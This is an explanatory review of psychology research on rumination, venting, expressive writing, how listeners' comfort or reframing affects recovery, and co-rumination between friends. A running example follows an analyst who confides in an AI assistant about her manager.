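Rumination doesn't have to be about the offence to have this effect. In the 42-student experiment, the prompts were about the students themselves ("what kind of a person you are"), and those who ruminated didn't report thinking about the anagrams any more than the others. *The impact of rumination on aggressive thoughts, feelings, arousal, and behaviour* (Pedersen, Denson and colleagues, 2011) found that thinking about oneself and thinking about the offence both made people more aggressive than distraction did. Thinking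 about the offence raised blood pressure and brought aggressive actions to mind, whereas thinking about oneself produced more self-critical feelings. The analyst, who is angry at her manager and ashamed that she "just sat there", may be doing both.

How people spend even one minute thinking about an upsetting event can affect how angry they stay. In *Sequential effects of reappraisal and rumination on anger* (Peuters, Kalokerinos and colleagues, 2019), 156 students recalled an unresolved event that still made them angry. Some then ruminated for a minute, thinking about what had triggered their feelings. The others, in two groups, spent the minute imagining how an outsider who wished everyone well would see the event. On a scale from 0 to 6, anger stayed at around 3 among the students who ruminated, but fell from 3.25 to 2.31 and from 3.46 to 2.50 in the two groups who took the outsider's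 view.

Everyone then spent a second minute either ruminating or taking the outsider's view. Students who switched from ruminating to the outsider's view became somewhat less angry. Afterward, all the students looked at a picture of a ball of yarn for 30 seconds, and average anger fell by at least half a point in every group. Anger seems to fade fairly quickly once people stop dwelling on what upset them. This fits Bushman's punching-bag results, where thinking about the critic may only have slowed the students' recovery.

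### Asking why and asking how

Some people go over a problem and end up with a plan. In *Constructive and unconstructive repetitive thought* (2008), the psychologist Edward Watkins argued that the outcome depends partly on how abstractly a person thinks. Abstract thinking is about causes, meanings and consequences in general. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives the examples "why is this always happening to me?" and "what if I never get over this?" Concrete thinking is about how a particular event unfolded and what to do next.

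Abstract questions can be hard to stop thinking about because they have no clear answer. The analyst could find out whether the manager named her in a covering note, but no fact she finds will settle why people are like this. *Autobiographical memory coherence in emotional disorders* also suggests that someone searching her memory for a particular event may first reach a general category, such as "all the times I failed", and start ruminating about that. This keeps her from reaching the details, and without them it is hard to build a story that has an ending.

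Watkins and Moberly (2009) tested this idea in *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria* by training people to think more concretely. They recruited people who had been in a low mood for at least two weekly assessments. All of them learned relaxation, and some also practised thinking about upsetting events in specific detail. After a week of daily exercises with recordings, those who had practised concrete thinking had fewer symptoms of depression than those who had only relaxed. They also ruminated less, but that difference was only marginally significant.

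A later six-week programme had depressed patients recall the sensory details of an event, notice the order in which things happened and work out the next steps. According to *Memory Specificity Training for Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, these patients overgeneralised less afterwards than those who had relaxation training or ordinary care. But the programme had no clear advantage over relaxation in reducing depression itself. Practising concrete thinking probably helps, although other structured exercises might help about as much.

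It is less clear whether a few minutes of concrete thinking improves someone's mood. *Effects of abstract versus concrete rumination about anger on affect* (Heinzel, Moulds and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, students who thought abstractly about a recent failure stayed upset, while those who thought concretely felt better. Several others found no difference.

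Heinzel and colleagues asked 120 people to recall an event from the past year that still made them angry. Each person thought about it for eight minutes in an abstract way and eight minutes in a concrete way. Anger rose by a similar amount after both. The study included no period without instructions, so recalling the event might itself have caused some of the rise.

One possible explanation is that "concrete" covers two different activities. Heinzel and colleagues asked people to focus on their experience of the event, including exactly how it unfolded. They didn't ask anyone to plan what to do about it. The analyst could spend an hour describing the manager's tie, the directors' nods and the exact words on the title slide, and only get angrier. If she spent that hour deciding what to write to him, her thinking would be just as concrete, but she would end up with an email. The training programmes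 included next steps, which may be why they helped.

### Watching from a distance

Asking why can help if people step back from the upsetting event, although Watkins's account might suggest that it is always a mistake. In *When asking "why" does not hurt* (2005), Ethan Kross, Özlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel had people recall an argument or other upsetting event involving someone else. Some relived it through their own eyes, while others watched it as an onlooker would. Within each group, some people thought about what they had felt and others about why they had felt it. People who asked why as onlookers stayed calmer, and a second experiment found the same effect.

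In that second experiment, people seemed to stay calmer partly because they thought about the event more abstractly. "I was angry because I'd had no warning and no time to answer" and "people always walk over me" are both abstract, but the first explains one event and the second judges the analyst's whole life. Abstract thinking may help when it puts an event in context and hurt when it turns the event into a judgment of oneself. That would reconcile this result with Watkins's apparently contradictory findings, though it goes beyond what either group tested.

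Other studies partly support distancing. Moran and Eyal's 2022 meta-analysis found that taking a more distant perspective reduced the intensity of emotions by about half a standard deviation on average. The outsider's view that lowered anger in Peuters and colleagues' experiment is a similar technique, although it also involved looking for positives. Kross and colleagues later tried distancing with depressed patients. *An experimental study of a virtual reality counselling paradigm using embodied self-dialogue* summarises their finding that patients who took a distant view of a sad event had fewer depressive thoughts and less negative feeling than patients who relived it.

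How distancing works is less certain. Kross and Ayduk proposed that people who step back spend less time recounting what happened and more time reconstruing it, or finding a new way to understand it. *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* reports an experiment with about 380 people that didn't find this. Instructions to step back made people feel more distant from the event (d = 0.50), but they recounted slightly more than people who relived it and reconstrued no more. Someone can apparently feel detached from an event and still go over the same facts.

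### Putting an experience into words

Most of these experiments had people think in silence, whereas the analyst is writing to an AI assistant that replies. Research on expressive writing is closer to her situation because participants write, though they get no reply. In a 1986 study, James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall had 46 students write for 15 minutes on each of four days. Some wrote about trivial subjects and others about the most upsetting events of their lives. Students who wrote about both the facts of those events and their feelings about them felt worse immediately afterwards, but they visited the student health centre less often over the next six months.

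Later studies found much smaller benefits than this suggested. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies found an average benefit of r = 0.075, or about d = 0.15. Writing seemed to help more when people had specific instructions and wrote in at least three sessions of at least 15 minutes each. In 2018, Reinhold and colleagues found no lasting effect on depressive symptoms across 39 trials. Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 studies with long follow-ups found a small reduction in depression, anxiety and stress (g = −0.12). Expressive writing takes little time and probably helps a little, but four evenings of it are unlikely to end the analyst's distress.

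Psychological debriefing, which was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, did worse. A counsellor would meet survivors of an accident or disaster once, often within days, and take them through what had happened, what they had thought and how they had felt. A 2002 Cochrane review of randomised trials found no evidence that a single session with an individual prevented the disorder. In one trial with burn patients, 26% of those who were debriefed had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who weren't. The debriefed patients had more severe burns to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. But in a trial with road accident survivors, among people who were very distressed at first, those who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later, while those who weren't had largely recovered.

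In both methods, people put facts and feelings into words, so doing that can't be enough on its own to make them feel better. The writers returned to the event over several days, chose their own pace and often wrote about something long past. The accident survivors had one session, soon after the event, at a pace somebody else set. Any of these differences might explain the results, but the trials don't show which one does. The debriefing results are a reason for caution about pressing very distressed people for details, but they don't predict what will happen to the analyst, who hasn't survived a disaster.

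*The psychophysiology of narrating distressing experiences* (Pasupathi, Wainryb and colleagues, 2023) found that telling the story of a distressing event raised arousal more than silently remembering it. Telling a story takes effort, so the higher arousal doesn't mean that telling it was harmful. Two earlier experiments, one on sadness with 93 people and one on anger with 89, compared storytelling with distraction, reappraisal and simply facing the event again. Telling the story reduced the emotion, particularly when people used the past tense and included some positive feelings. But people who are already calming down may find it easier to tell that kind of story, so the wording could be a result of feeling better as well as a cause.

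### What to look for in a transcript

These findings suggest some features that a reader could look for in a conversation like the analyst's. The examples are invented.

| Feature | More likely to prolong distress | More likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Change between messages | The tenth message repeats the first with no new fact, interpretation or plan | A later message adds or revises something ("Actually, two of the directors had seen my draft") |
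| Scope | "This always happens to me" | "He left my name off this report" |
| Kind of question | "Why are people like this?" | "What do I say to him on Monday?" |
| Use of detail | Replays the scene ("He's standing there smirking") | Uses a detail to explain or decide something ("He had my file open, so he can't say he forgot") |
| Viewpoint | Relives the event as if it were happening now | Looks back at it ("I froze because I had no warning") |
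| Alternatives | "If only I'd spoken up" | "Next time I'll introduce the report myself" |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Repetition without progress is part of the definition of rumination, and experiments on both sadness and anger support the claim that it prolongs distress. The evidence for judging scope is also reasonably good, at least for depression. The tense of a story is weaker evidence, and many people describe past events in the present tense simply because it is livelier.

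The word "why" is a poor sign of harmful rumination by itself, since the analyst could ask it about her whole life or about one silent moment in a meeting. Strong language is also unreliable, because people in Pennebaker's writing studies felt worse right after the sessions that helped them most. An upset message might likewise be part of a conversation that eventually helps.

A reader should therefore compare messages instead of judging one alone. Pennebaker and two colleagues found that people whose health improved after expressive writing had tended to use more words such as "because" and "realise" over the days they wrote. Suppose the analyst's first message calls her manager a thief. If her sixth says "I think I'm angrier with myself for not speaking", she has found something new, even though she is still angry. She is probably ruminating if it only repeats that he is a thief and adds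 that he is a liar, even if she writes fluently.

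## How a listener's reply changes what talking does

The assistant answers the analyst within seconds, and its answer affects what she thinks about next. If it writes "That sounds awful", she will probably go on describing the meeting. If it asks whether the directors already knew who had written the report, she has to consider something new. Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain, has studied such conversations since the late 1980s. He argues that whether talking brings recovery or only relief depends largely on the listener's reply.

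### Rimé's model

*Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) reports that people tell someone about 89 to 100% of their emotional experiences, and that most people start talking the same day. In a survey of 1,024 people, 89% agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief.

According to the model in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012), people feel a negative emotion when an event conflicts with what they expected, and they store the event in memory along with their feelings and their appraisal of it. Three kinds of thought can then keep bringing the event to mind: a goal it blocked, such as the analyst's wish for the directors to know her work; a belief it contradicted, perhaps that good work gets noticed; and the original appraisal, "He's a thief".

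When she tells the story, she recalls the meeting, judges it as she did before, and gets angry again. Just putting the event into words should therefore make her feel worse for a while. To recover, she has to do what Rimé calls cognitive work, which means changing one of the thoughts that keep the memory active, for example by finding another way to get credit or by seeing the manager's behaviour differently.

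Distressed people also want to be close to someone, and a listener's comfort meets that need. But comfort doesn't change how they appraise what happened, so Rimé expects the relief to fade within hours and the urge to talk to return. People can easily mistake this relief for recovery, which would explain why so many believe in venting.

According to the model, listeners seldom prompt cognitive work. People who have just had a shock tend to hold on to the goal they were pursuing and aren't open to another view. Most say they share negative emotions to get support or comfort, and few say they want to see the event differently. Listeners also talk less as the story gets more intense, and instead move closer or touch the person. An AI assistant can't touch anyone, so it has to offer comfort in words.

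### Talking that feels helpful but changes little

Rimé's group first looked for a link between talking and recovery in everyday life. They asked people how strong an emotion had been, how much they had talked about it, and how strongly they still felt it when they remembered the event. Across these studies, the amount of talking generally had no significant relation to how far the emotion had faded. Emotions that people had kept secret were also no stronger when remembered than those they had shared. These comparisons could hide a real benefit, because people talk more about worse events and are less willing to talk about shame and guilt.

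In the first experiment in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, Zech and Rimé (2005) assigned some people to spend 20 minutes telling an experimenter about the most upsetting event of their lives, focusing on either their feelings or the facts. They assigned others to talk about something trivial. The upsetting event's emotional impact didn't differ significantly between the groups at any point in the next two months. At the end, though, those who had talked about their feelings rated the session as more meaningful and interesting than the others did.

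In the second, larger experiment, 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers who had a recent bad experience they hadn't got over. Some volunteers talked about that experience, some about a different emotional event, some about trivial matters, and some didn't talk at all. Three days later, the experience had lost a similar amount of its force in all four groups. But volunteers who had talked about either kind of emotional event found the session more useful and relieving, and said it had helped them put their thoughts in order.

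An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that not every thoughtful question helps. 127 students each interviewed someone about a recent negative event, and some of the interviewers emphasised what the event had meant to the person. A week later, the people they interviewed had recovered no better than those who had talked about facts or feelings. Asking the analyst what the meeting means to her may just lead her to repeat her first answer.

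In two experiments, from 1993 and 2000, however, people who talked about an upsetting film felt less stressed or more positive when they saw it again 48 hours later than people who had only watched it. These results suggest that talking can sometimes help by itself, though a film may be easier to get over than the worst event of one's life.

### An experiment that separated comfort from reframing

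None of these studies could show what the listener contributed. Nils and Rimé had 89 second-year psychology students each bring someone close to them to the laboratory. About two thirds of these guests were close friends, and the rest were partners or siblings. Each guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film alone. It included interviews with girls who had been sexually exploited as children, footage of cruelty at livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps.

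Meanwhile, the student read instructions for a conversation of five to ten minutes. All the students asked the same basic questions, but half had to be warm and sympathetic while the other half had to stay detached. Half of each group also had to reframe the film by explaining that the footage had done some good, since it had helped to close the markets and convict Nazis at Nuremberg, and that people also do admirable things, such as developing vaccines. The other students gave no opinion about the film.

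The guests rated their feelings right after the conversation. Two days later, 81 of them came back, rewatched the film and rated their feelings again.

| Average score | Comfort and reframing | Comfort only | Reframing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset after the conversation (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset after the second viewing (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the listener after the conversation (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
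| Loneliness after the conversation (20–100) | 29.78 | 31.45 | 35.05 | 35.13 |
| How much the conversation had helped, rated two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

Reframing made the most difference to distress. Guests whose friends had reframed the film averaged 6.17 for upset after the conversation, compared with 7.10 for the others (d ≈ 0.5). After the second viewing, the averages were 5.70 and 7.08 (d ≈ 0.6). The effect therefore lasted two days and was still present after guests watched the distressing film again, which is close to what recovery means here.

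Guests with a sympathetic listener felt closer to that person (6.46 against 5.95) and less lonely (30.60 against 35.09), but neither difference remained two days later. They were also more upset just after the conversation than guests with a detached listener (7.01 against 6.23). That difference was barely significant and had disappeared by the second viewing. Even so, they rated the conversation as somewhat more helpful (4.51 against 3.96), though this difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

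The comforted guests showed no relief on the measures of distress, but they felt closer to their friend and, two days later, tended to say that talking had helped. Nils and Rimé describe this as temporary relief, but it might be more accurate to say that the guests felt cared for while still upset.

Guests who got both comfort and reframing felt about as close to their friends as those who got comfort alone, and they rated the conversation higher than any other group did. They were more upset at the second viewing than those who got only reframing (6.09 against 5.30), but with about 20 people in each group this could easily be chance. Seven years later, the review *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) cited this experiment as evidence that reframing makes people lonelier. The original scores don't support that,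 because reframing had no significant effect on loneliness, and among guests with a detached listener, average loneliness was almost identical with or without it.

Nils and Rimé also didn't measure distress between the film and the conversation, and no group watched the film without talking, so it's unclear whether the comfort groups became more upset or the detached groups calmed down faster. A close friend who suddenly shows no empathy is also an odd comparison. The friend's coldness could have harmed closeness and so explain part of the difference between groups. Experiments on validation and invalidation have the same problem.

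"Reframing" also included more than a new interpretation. Students were instructed to insist that the guest's feelings were normal and legitimate, which is validation. They were also instructed to say that such reactions could be overcome, which may have led guests to think they should report feeling better. The students also had actual good news to pass on. An assistant that has read only the analyst's side has no news about the manager, so it can only ask questions or suggest possibilities.

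The students who offered comfort alone weren't allowed to give opinions about the film, and those who also reframed it had to take a positive view. None was told to endorse the guest's account of events, so the experiment can't show what happens when a listener agrees that someone is a thief.

### Replies that challenge, and replies in writing

An experiment that Lepore and three colleagues published in 2004 found something similar. After watching an upsetting film, some people talked to a listener who questioned their perspective, some talked to a listener who validated it, some talked alone, and some didn't talk. Only the people whose listener questioned their perspective recovered significantly better than those who didn't talk. This doesn't establish that questioning helped more than validation, because those two groups may have differed little from each other. But it does count against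 the belief that a supportive listener is enough.

The study closest to the analyst's situation is Batenburg and Das's *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (2014). They had 115 people, mostly students, write for 15 minutes about a stressful event in their own lives. Some explored their deepest emotions, while others wrote about consequences, opportunities and how they had coped. Many then got a short reply that Batenburg and Das had written in advance but presented as coming from another participant. There were two versions, one comforting and one reframing, and neither was adapted to the person's story. In the comforting version, the supposed participant claimed to have been through something similar and to understand. In the reframing version, they stressed learning from the experience and coping better next time.

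Among people who had written about their emotions, those who got the reframing message averaged 1.64 for negative feelings afterwards, on a five-point scale. Those who got the comforting message averaged 2.35, which was no better than the 2.19 average for people who got no reply. The reply made no significant difference to people who had already reappraised the event in their writing.

People rated the two messages as almost equally pleasant, appropriate and supportive (3.17 for reframing and 3.21 for comfort). Their ratings were also barely related to how they felt after reading the message (r = 0.09). A developer with only the ratings would have concluded that the messages worked equally well.

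The evidence for this result is limited. Batenburg and Das measured feelings only once, just after the reply, so their experiment can show immediate relief but not recovery. Each message went to only about 18 of the people who had written about their emotions. The reframing message also began by admiring how the writer had dealt with the situation, so people may have felt better partly because a stranger had praised them.

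People chatting online also seem to do better with a broader view. In *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2019), cues during a computer chat led some people to recount the emotional details of a bad experience and others to think about it from a wider perspective. Those who took the wider perspective felt less bad and had a greater sense of closure. They also more often used "you" to mean people in general, as in "you can't always get what you want". This matches the research on distancing and suggests that a typed conversation can steer someone towards a more distant view. The study doesn't show whether the wider view helped or recounting did harm, since either would produce a difference between the two groups.

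### When the listener isn't the one who caused the anger

The experiments described so far mostly concerned distress in general, but the analyst is angry at a particular man. Jennifer Parlamis has studied anger at a particular person, and her results fit the model less well.

Parlamis, Allred and Block (2010), in *Letting off steam or just steaming?*, compared people who vented to the offender, to a third party or to nobody. People who vented to the offender did not differ significantly in anger from those who didn't vent, but people who vented to a third party ended up angrier. They also held the offender more responsible, and this blame statistically accounted for part of the difference in anger. One explanation is that nobody is there to speak for the offender, so the venter comes to blame the offender more. But Parlamis and colleagues didn't measure anger before the venting, so they couldn't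 tell how much anyone's anger had risen.

Parlamis (2010) varied the reply in *Venting Anger*. A reinforcing reply attributed the offence to something about the offender that he could have controlled, as in "He did it because he's selfish". A reinterpreting reply attributed it to circumstances he couldn't control, such as an order from above to present the report himself. When the reply came from the offender, reinforcing made people angrier and reinterpreting made them less angry. When it came from a third party, neither reply changed anger significantly.

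This seems to count against reframing by an assistant, which is always a third party. It also gives little support to the worry that an assistant will make the analyst angrier by agreeing with her, since a third party's reinforcing replies didn't significantly increase anger. Parlamis may have missed a modest effect, but the results are still a reason to doubt that a listener's words will change someone's anger at another person as readily as they change distress about a film.

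The two sets of findings may differ because some listeners knew more than others. If the manager tells the analyst that the managing director made him present the report, she learns something about his motives, assuming she believes him, whereas a friend who suggests the same thing is guessing. The students in Nils and Rimé's experiment were more like the manager, because they had facts to offer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, an assistant should expect speculating about the manager's motives to help less than helping the analyst find out what happened.

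### From films and memories to a real grievance

In each film experiment, participants all saw the same film and researchers assigned the replies at random, so a difference between groups probably came from the reply. But participants knew the film was over and that nobody in it had wronged them, whereas the analyst may see her manager every day, and he may wrong her again. Showing people a film twice is a reasonable way to test whether an image still upsets them as much, but a poor way to predict how the analyst will feel when she next sits opposite her manager.

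*Venting as emotion regulation* (Parlamis, 2012) again compared replies from offenders and third parties, and had people recall something that had made them angry. Relying on recalled anger is a weakness because people had probably had time to cool down and settle on a version of what had happened. A reply might have more or less effect on someone who is still furious and working out whom to blame.

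Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may suit people best just after an upsetting event, and reframing later, once they are more open to it. Their experiment doesn't show this, since reframing worked within minutes of the film. Batenburg and Das also expected comfort to suit people who had just written about their emotions, and found the opposite. But nearly two thirds of their participants were writing about something that had happened about a year or more earlier. Neither study involved people in the first hours after an upsetting event in their own lives, so the advice to comfort first is plausible but largely untested.

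There is stronger evidence that people can feel helped without recovering than that reframing produces recovery. Besides the film studies, Zech and Rimé had volunteers talk about real events that still troubled them, and the volunteers liked the session but didn't recover any faster. The evidence for reframing comes mainly from a few film studies and some short conversations.

### What people want to hear

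Even if reframing works, people may not ask for it. In the first experiment of *I hear you (not)* (2018), 187 people read a fake article and then told a camera, as if on a video call with a friend, about a time when they had worried about losing someone. Depending on the group, the article claimed that what helps people recover is comfort, a different perspective, or simply talking. On average, people wanted comfort more than a new perspective. Those who had read in favour of a new perspective, and had been asked to seek one, wanted it more, but their wish for comfort hardly changed.

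People seeking comfort named their emotions more often, while those seeking a new perspective talked more about how they judged the situation. In two further experiments, listeners didn't notice the difference and generally assumed that the speaker wanted comfort. "He's a thief, everyone in that room knew it" is nearly all judgment, so it could be a hint that the analyst would welcome another view, but a human listener would probably miss it.

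Listeners also have social reasons to choose comfort. Rimé and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users in which those who reassured and comforted others tended to gain followers, while those who offered new ways of seeing a problem tended to do worse. But the more comforting users may have been more likeable in other ways.

People can see reframing as helpful. Pauw, Kirin and Righetti (2026), in *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?*, asked 993 people in relationships how helpful they would find seven kinds of response from their partner. Participants imagined being upset and wanting either to feel better or to get work done. In both cases, the highest-rated responses were accepting the person's feelings, helping them to see the situation differently and helping them to solve the problem. But participants were rating a partner's behaviour in the abstract, and someone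 who likes the idea of a fresh perspective may be less pleased to get one in the middle of an argument about their boss.

### Talking over weeks and months

Most of these experiments ended within days, but people may talk about a grievance for months. Rimé and colleagues describe a study by Antonietta Curci and Rimé (2012) that followed women after a distressing event. More than half were still talking about it both three and six months later.

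Curci and Rimé considered whether talking kept the emotion alive and so created a need for more talking, or whether the event was simply hard to get over. They found that how much the women had talked at one point predicted how much they talked at the next, and the link grew stronger over time (0.34 for the first interval and 0.61 for the second). How far the women had recovered hardly predicted later talking (−0.10 and 0.01). Rimé and colleagues take this as clear support for the first explanation.

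The results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. Some women may talk more than others about everything, which would also make earlier talking predict later talking. Some events, such as a long court case, keep giving people new things to discuss. Earlier work by the same group also found that people keep talking more about events that still upset them. In six of eight such studies, though, lingering emotion was more closely related to the need to talk than to how much people talked, perhaps because people sensed that their friends had heard enough.

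The effect of venting may also depend on how many people someone can turn to, although the evidence conflicts. In *To vent or not to vent*, Trần and Szabó (2023) studied international students in New Zealand. Among students with plenty of support, those who vented tended to feel worse over time. Among those with few people to turn to, venting was associated with fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. They suggest that students with many contacts may vent to people who respond badly, while students with few may be more careful about how they vent. But in *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, Pauw, Medland and colleagues (2022) found that social support predicted how much people shared their emotions in daily life but not how well sharing worked for them. It would be premature to assume that venting to an assistant helps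 lonely people and harms everyone else.

The two later studies by Pauw, Kirin and Righetti challenge Rimé's model most directly. In one, 361 people described how their partner usually responded to their negative feelings. Those whose partners accepted their feelings or offered another perspective were more likely to say their partner could make them feel better. Practical advice made no significant difference to that judgement.

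In the other study, 494 people chose a personal goal, often related to health or work, that was causing them negative feelings. They rated those feelings then and again a month later, when they also reported how their partner had responded. Distress fell on average from 4.40 to 3.66 on a seven-point scale. It fell more among people whose partners had helped them solve problems, and less among people whose partners had reframed the situation or had kept going over the negative feelings with them. So the response that people credited with making them feel better in the first study was associated with less improvement in this one, while practical help showed the opposite pattern.

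This doesn't show that reframing is harmful. Partners may have tried harder to offer another view when someone stayed upset, and people who were still upset after a month may have remembered their partner's responses differently. But the result does reveal a gap in Rimé's model, which groups advice and information with reframing as cognitive replies, even though they were linked to different outcomes in this study. Someone who is worried about money may get more help from a budget than from a new way of looking at the debt. However, the partners who helped to solve problems may have been dealing with problems that could be solved.

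## Co-rumination: when friends go over problems together

Suppose the analyst does discuss her manager every lunchtime with a colleague who has her own grievances against him. On Tuesday they go over the meeting again, guess at why he did it, and wonder what he'll take next. The colleague says she would have walked out, then describes what he did to her in March. Lunches like this probably make the two women better friends. Psychologists have studied for more than twenty years whether such conversations also make people more depressed and anxious.

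The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in 2002, defining it as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship", meaning one between two people. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* lists its five parts: talking about problems a lot, encouraging each other to do so, rehashing the same problem, speculating about it, and dwelling on negative feelings. In Rose's questionnaire, which covers all five, people rate how well each statement describes them and a close friend, and researchers average the ratings. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, used a nine-item version with ratings from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (really true). One item is about trying to work out every bad thing that might happen because of a problem.

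Because the score is an average, two friends who talk about problems constantly but calmly could get the same score as two who seldom mention them but always end up in despair when they do. The score also has no natural cut-off, so in practice "excessively" means more than other people.

### Closer friendships, more symptoms

Rose gave her questionnaire to 608 American pupils in four grades, aged roughly 8 to 15. Pupils who co-ruminated more had closer and better friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys, which helped explain why they had both better friendships and more symptoms.

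Because Rose measured everything at once, she couldn't tell what came first. In 2007, she and two colleagues, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller, followed 813 pupils in the same grades for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start tended to become more depressed and anxious, and their friendships tended to improve. Girls who started with more symptoms or better friendships also went on to co-ruminate more. Among boys, co-rumination predicted better friendships but not more symptoms.

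Rose called this combination a trade-off. Confiding in someone builds trust, which encourages both friends to keep doing it, while dwelling on the problem keeps them upset. Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, point out that Rose's first study supports this division, because co-rumination was linked to friendship through its overlap with ordinary self-disclosure and to distress through its overlap with solitary rumination. If that is right, the analyst and her colleague could in principle keep the closeness and avoid most of the distress by confiding in each other without dwelling on the problem.

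### How strong the links are

Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults. The average correlation between co-rumination and depressive symptoms was 0.128 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.150). This is a small link, since co-rumination is associated with less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. An earlier meta-analysis of 38 studies found average correlations between 0.14 and 0.26 across several measures of depression and anxiety. All of these are well below the correlation of about 0.5 for solitary rumination. The difference may arise because a friend's company offsets some of the harm of dwelling on problems, or because questionnaires on solitary rumination overlap with the symptoms themselves.

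Both meta-analyses were about symptoms, so there is no equally precise estimate of the benefit to friendship. In Malamut and Andrews's study of 579 Finnish pupils, scores on the traditional questionnaire correlated at 0.30 with symptoms but only 0.09 with how close and satisfied pupils felt in their friendships. The friendship correlation probably understates the benefit, because pupils answered the questionnaire about their closest friend, while the friendship score was an average across all the classmates they counted as friends. When pupils instead rated co-rumination with each classmate they talked to about problems, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.22 with symptoms and 0.20 with friendship.

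The gender difference in co-rumination is less clear than it first seemed. The earlier meta-analysis found that girls and women score about half a standard deviation higher than boys and men. But most studies ask about a same-sex friend, and boys more often confide in girls. Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, cite research in which the difference disappeared when people could answer about any friend. Dong and colleagues found no sign that the link between co-rumination and depression depends on gender, which counts against the 2007 idea that co-rumination harms only girls.

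### Stress hormones and an experiment

Jennifer Byrd-Craven and her colleagues had pairs of female friends discuss a problem for half an hour and measured their levels of the stress hormone cortisol before and after (SPSP's *Female friends who coruminate together stay together* describes the design). The more a pair co-ruminated, according to observers, the higher their cortisol. Pairs who talked about something other than problems showed no such link. Live Science's *Bonding Over Problems Can Make Women Anxious* adds that cortisol didn't rise in women who discussed problems without dwelling on them.

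The researchers decided which pairs would discuss problems but didn't control which pairs dwelt on them, so women with worse problems may have dwelt more and also found the subject more stressful. A rise in cortisol also isn't the same as anxiety, though the headline implied it was. Friends' hormones may influence how they talk. In *The role of co-rumination and adrenocortical attunement*, Rankin, Swearingen-Stanborough and colleagues (2018) found that how closely two women's cortisol matched before a conversation predicted how much they co-ruminated, which in turn predicted how closely it matched afterwards. They suggest that this matching helps women bond.

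Tudder and colleagues went further by telling some friends to co-ruminate. They recruited 172 pairs of close friends, mostly women and about 19 years old on average. In each pair, the researchers randomly picked one friend to describe their most serious current problem that didn't involve the other friend. They told 90 pairs to stay on topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dwell on negative emotions. The other 82 pairs talked as they normally would. Each conversation lasted eight minutes.

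| Average rating (1–7) | Talked naturally | Told to co-ruminate | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed and upset by the conversation | 1.92 | 2.62 | 0.47 |
| Ruminated during it | 3.12 | 3.44 | 0.25 |
| Felt understood and cared for by the friend | 6.24 | 6.44 | 0.27 |

On average, the results resembled Rose's trade-off, with more distress and slightly more closeness, but only listeners felt closer. Friends who described their own problem felt very well understood in both groups, so digging into it added stress without adding support, though their ratings were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Women who described a problem also ruminated about equally in both groups, perhaps because anyone asked to talk about her worst problem for eight minutes will dwell on it somewhat.

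The team also measured how strongly people's blood vessels resisted blood flow. Higher resistance under stress suggests that a person feels unable to meet the demands of a situation. Among women describing a problem, those in the co-rumination group showed higher resistance. But that measurement came from the first minute, when they had hardly started to co-ruminate, and the reaction soon faded. They had also just spent three minutes alone preparing to dig into their feelings, so they may have been dreading the task.

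This experiment is the best evidence that co-rumination itself is upsetting, because the researchers chose who would do it. It doesn't show that co-rumination causes depression, since the researchers didn't follow the friends beyond the session. The instructions were also more forceful than anything most friends would say to each other in ordinary conversation.

Another experiment suggests that a friend's presence can change how rumination affects mood. For *Rumination Versus Distraction*, 135 people each brought a friend of the same sex, and one person in each pair did the standard laboratory rumination and distraction tasks. The usual difference in mood between the two tasks disappeared. The friends weren't told to discuss anyone's problems, though, so the result is weak evidence about conversations spent dwelling on them.

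### Does co-rumination cause distress?

People who are already depressed have more problems to talk about, so we would expect co-rumination and depression to be correlated even if the talking did no harm. Following people over time helps, but the results conflict. *Clarifying co-rumination* (Starr and Davila, 2009) studied 83 girls in early adolescence. Those who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms, but their co-rumination didn't predict whether the symptoms got better or worse. With so few girls, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

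Distress also seems to spread between friends. Schwartz-Mette and Rose (2012), in *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships*, followed 274 pairs of friends for six months and found that people with a depressed friend tended to become more depressed themselves. Co-rumination helped to explain this, while ordinary self-disclosure did not. It is harder to explain this result by saying that distressed people talk more, because the distress began with the friend. But friends often share a school, a social circle and misfortunes, any of which could upset both of them.

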